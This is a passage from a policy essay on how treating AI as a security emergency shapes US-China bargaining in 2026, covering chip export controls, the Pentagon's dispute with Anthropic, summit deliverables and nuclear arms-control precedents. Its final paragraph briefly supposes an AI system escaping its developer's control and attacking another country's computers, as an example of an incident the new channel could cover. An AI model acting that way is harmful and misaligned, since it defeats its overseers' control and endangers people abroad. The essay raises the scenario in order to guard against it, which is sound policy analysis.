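The timing may mean that officials wanted to close a loophole regardless of the effect on the summit, or that they wanted another measure to bargain with. The administration may also have had no single plan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) describes divisions in the cabinet over how to respond to a scandal about advanced American chips reaching China.

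Trump's domestic audience may limit what he can trade away. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that a Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Legislators who accept that the chips are dangerous have reason to object when a president sells them, much as voters might punish a leader for breaking a public promise. Securitization can therefore make a concession politically damaging at home, even for a leader who never believed the threat was so serious.

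Treating AI as a security emergency can also make the concession worth less to the other side. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If Beijing thinks relying on American chips is a security risk, permission to buy them does little to compensate it for what it gives up in a deal.

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Beijing can easily soften a draft, so these controls may be as negotiable as those on rare earths.

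The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how a security claim can affect bargaining within a country. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had asked for assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Because the designation punished a company that had held out for terms, it gives other companies a reason not to do the same.

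Judges have disagreed about the government's claim. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

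### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then stopped for two years. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that shortly before the talks resumed, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technological rise. This distrust is a consequence of American export controls. Washington has repeatedly cited security when restricting Chinese companies, so Beijing has reason to suspect the same motive behind a safety proposal.

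Trump's public position was also discouraging. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). The same day, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue.

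The leaders signed no formal AI agreement at the summit, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Each government instead published its own list of results. The table separates what the governments put in writing from what officials only said.

| Date | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written lists |
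| September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Both governments' written lists |
| November | AI should always remain under human control | China's written account, as Xi's own view |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks |
| November | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

The Chinese and American lists from September nearly match. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the next exchange will take place in November, while the American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says it will take place by November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

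More seriously, neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

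The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are vaguer. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

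Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. An air defence system that fires automatically would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, doesn't mention the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House's written account did at least say that Biden and Xi both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

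Securitization didn't stop the two governments from talking about AI, and they tightened and relaxed chip controls while they talked. But they promised in writing only to keep talking. Nothing in the September lists limits what either country may build, sell or deploy.

In the column on making a deal, Thorbecke argues that the safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. Bessent likewise said the competition over AI wouldn't affect the military understanding. Separation would protect the talks during trade disputes, but it would also rule out some useful exchanges, such as access to chips in return for inspections.

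### Does anyone hold AI leadership sacred?

Some Americans and Chinese might refuse to give up the lead in AI for any benefit. To identify them, researchers would have to ask the usual survey question about sacred values and then test whether offering payment made respondents more opposed to giving up the lead.

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, about 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most respondents, then, weighed speed against other goals. They may still be unwilling to give up the lead itself, since some may expect the United States to stay ahead even with the rules. The question also didn't mention a deal with China.

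The 9% don't necessarily hold a sacred value either, because they may think the rules do little good. In China, self-censorship would make the answers harder to interpret.

A modern technology can become sacred to some people, as nuclear energy apparently did to a minority of Iranians. If leaders tie AI to national dignity for long enough, a similar minority might come to see it as sacred, and could continue to do so after the emergency ends.

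### When an emergency helps agreement

Fear for national survival has also led rivals to agree. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. President Kennedy had to win support for the treaty from people who already thought Soviet weapons threatened the country's survival. The military chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground and maintained its weapons laboratories, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

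The effect on bargaining seems to depend on what leaders say the danger is. In the worked example, officials could persuade both countries that the stake matters four times as much as they thought, or that an uncontrolled conflict would cost each side another 0.2.

| What both sides believe | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
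| The stake matters four times as much | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| Conflict costs each side another 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.15 |

Accepting the message "We must not let China win," which is about the stake, narrows the bargaining range, while accepting "We could both lose control of AI," which is about the losses from conflict, widens it. In this example, people who accept both messages have slightly less room for agreement than they started with.

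Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for claims about threats to a group much larger than one nation, such as humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 doctoral thesis that great powers often fail to act on such threats because they think of security in national terms. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of a catastrophe for humanity had put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda. That partly fits the more hopeful view, but the summit's modest results fit Sears's argument.

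University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States could have a security interest in making the race safer without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. The Soviet precedent supports this, because both superpowers kept testing underground and building new missiles after the 1963 test ban. That continued buildup also suggests that the benefits might be limited.

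Nuclear negotiators had some advantages, since everyone had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away. But they also took a step that AI negotiators could copy. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could write a similar definition for the new AI channel without giving up their hopes of leading in AI. It could cover, for example, an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in the other country.
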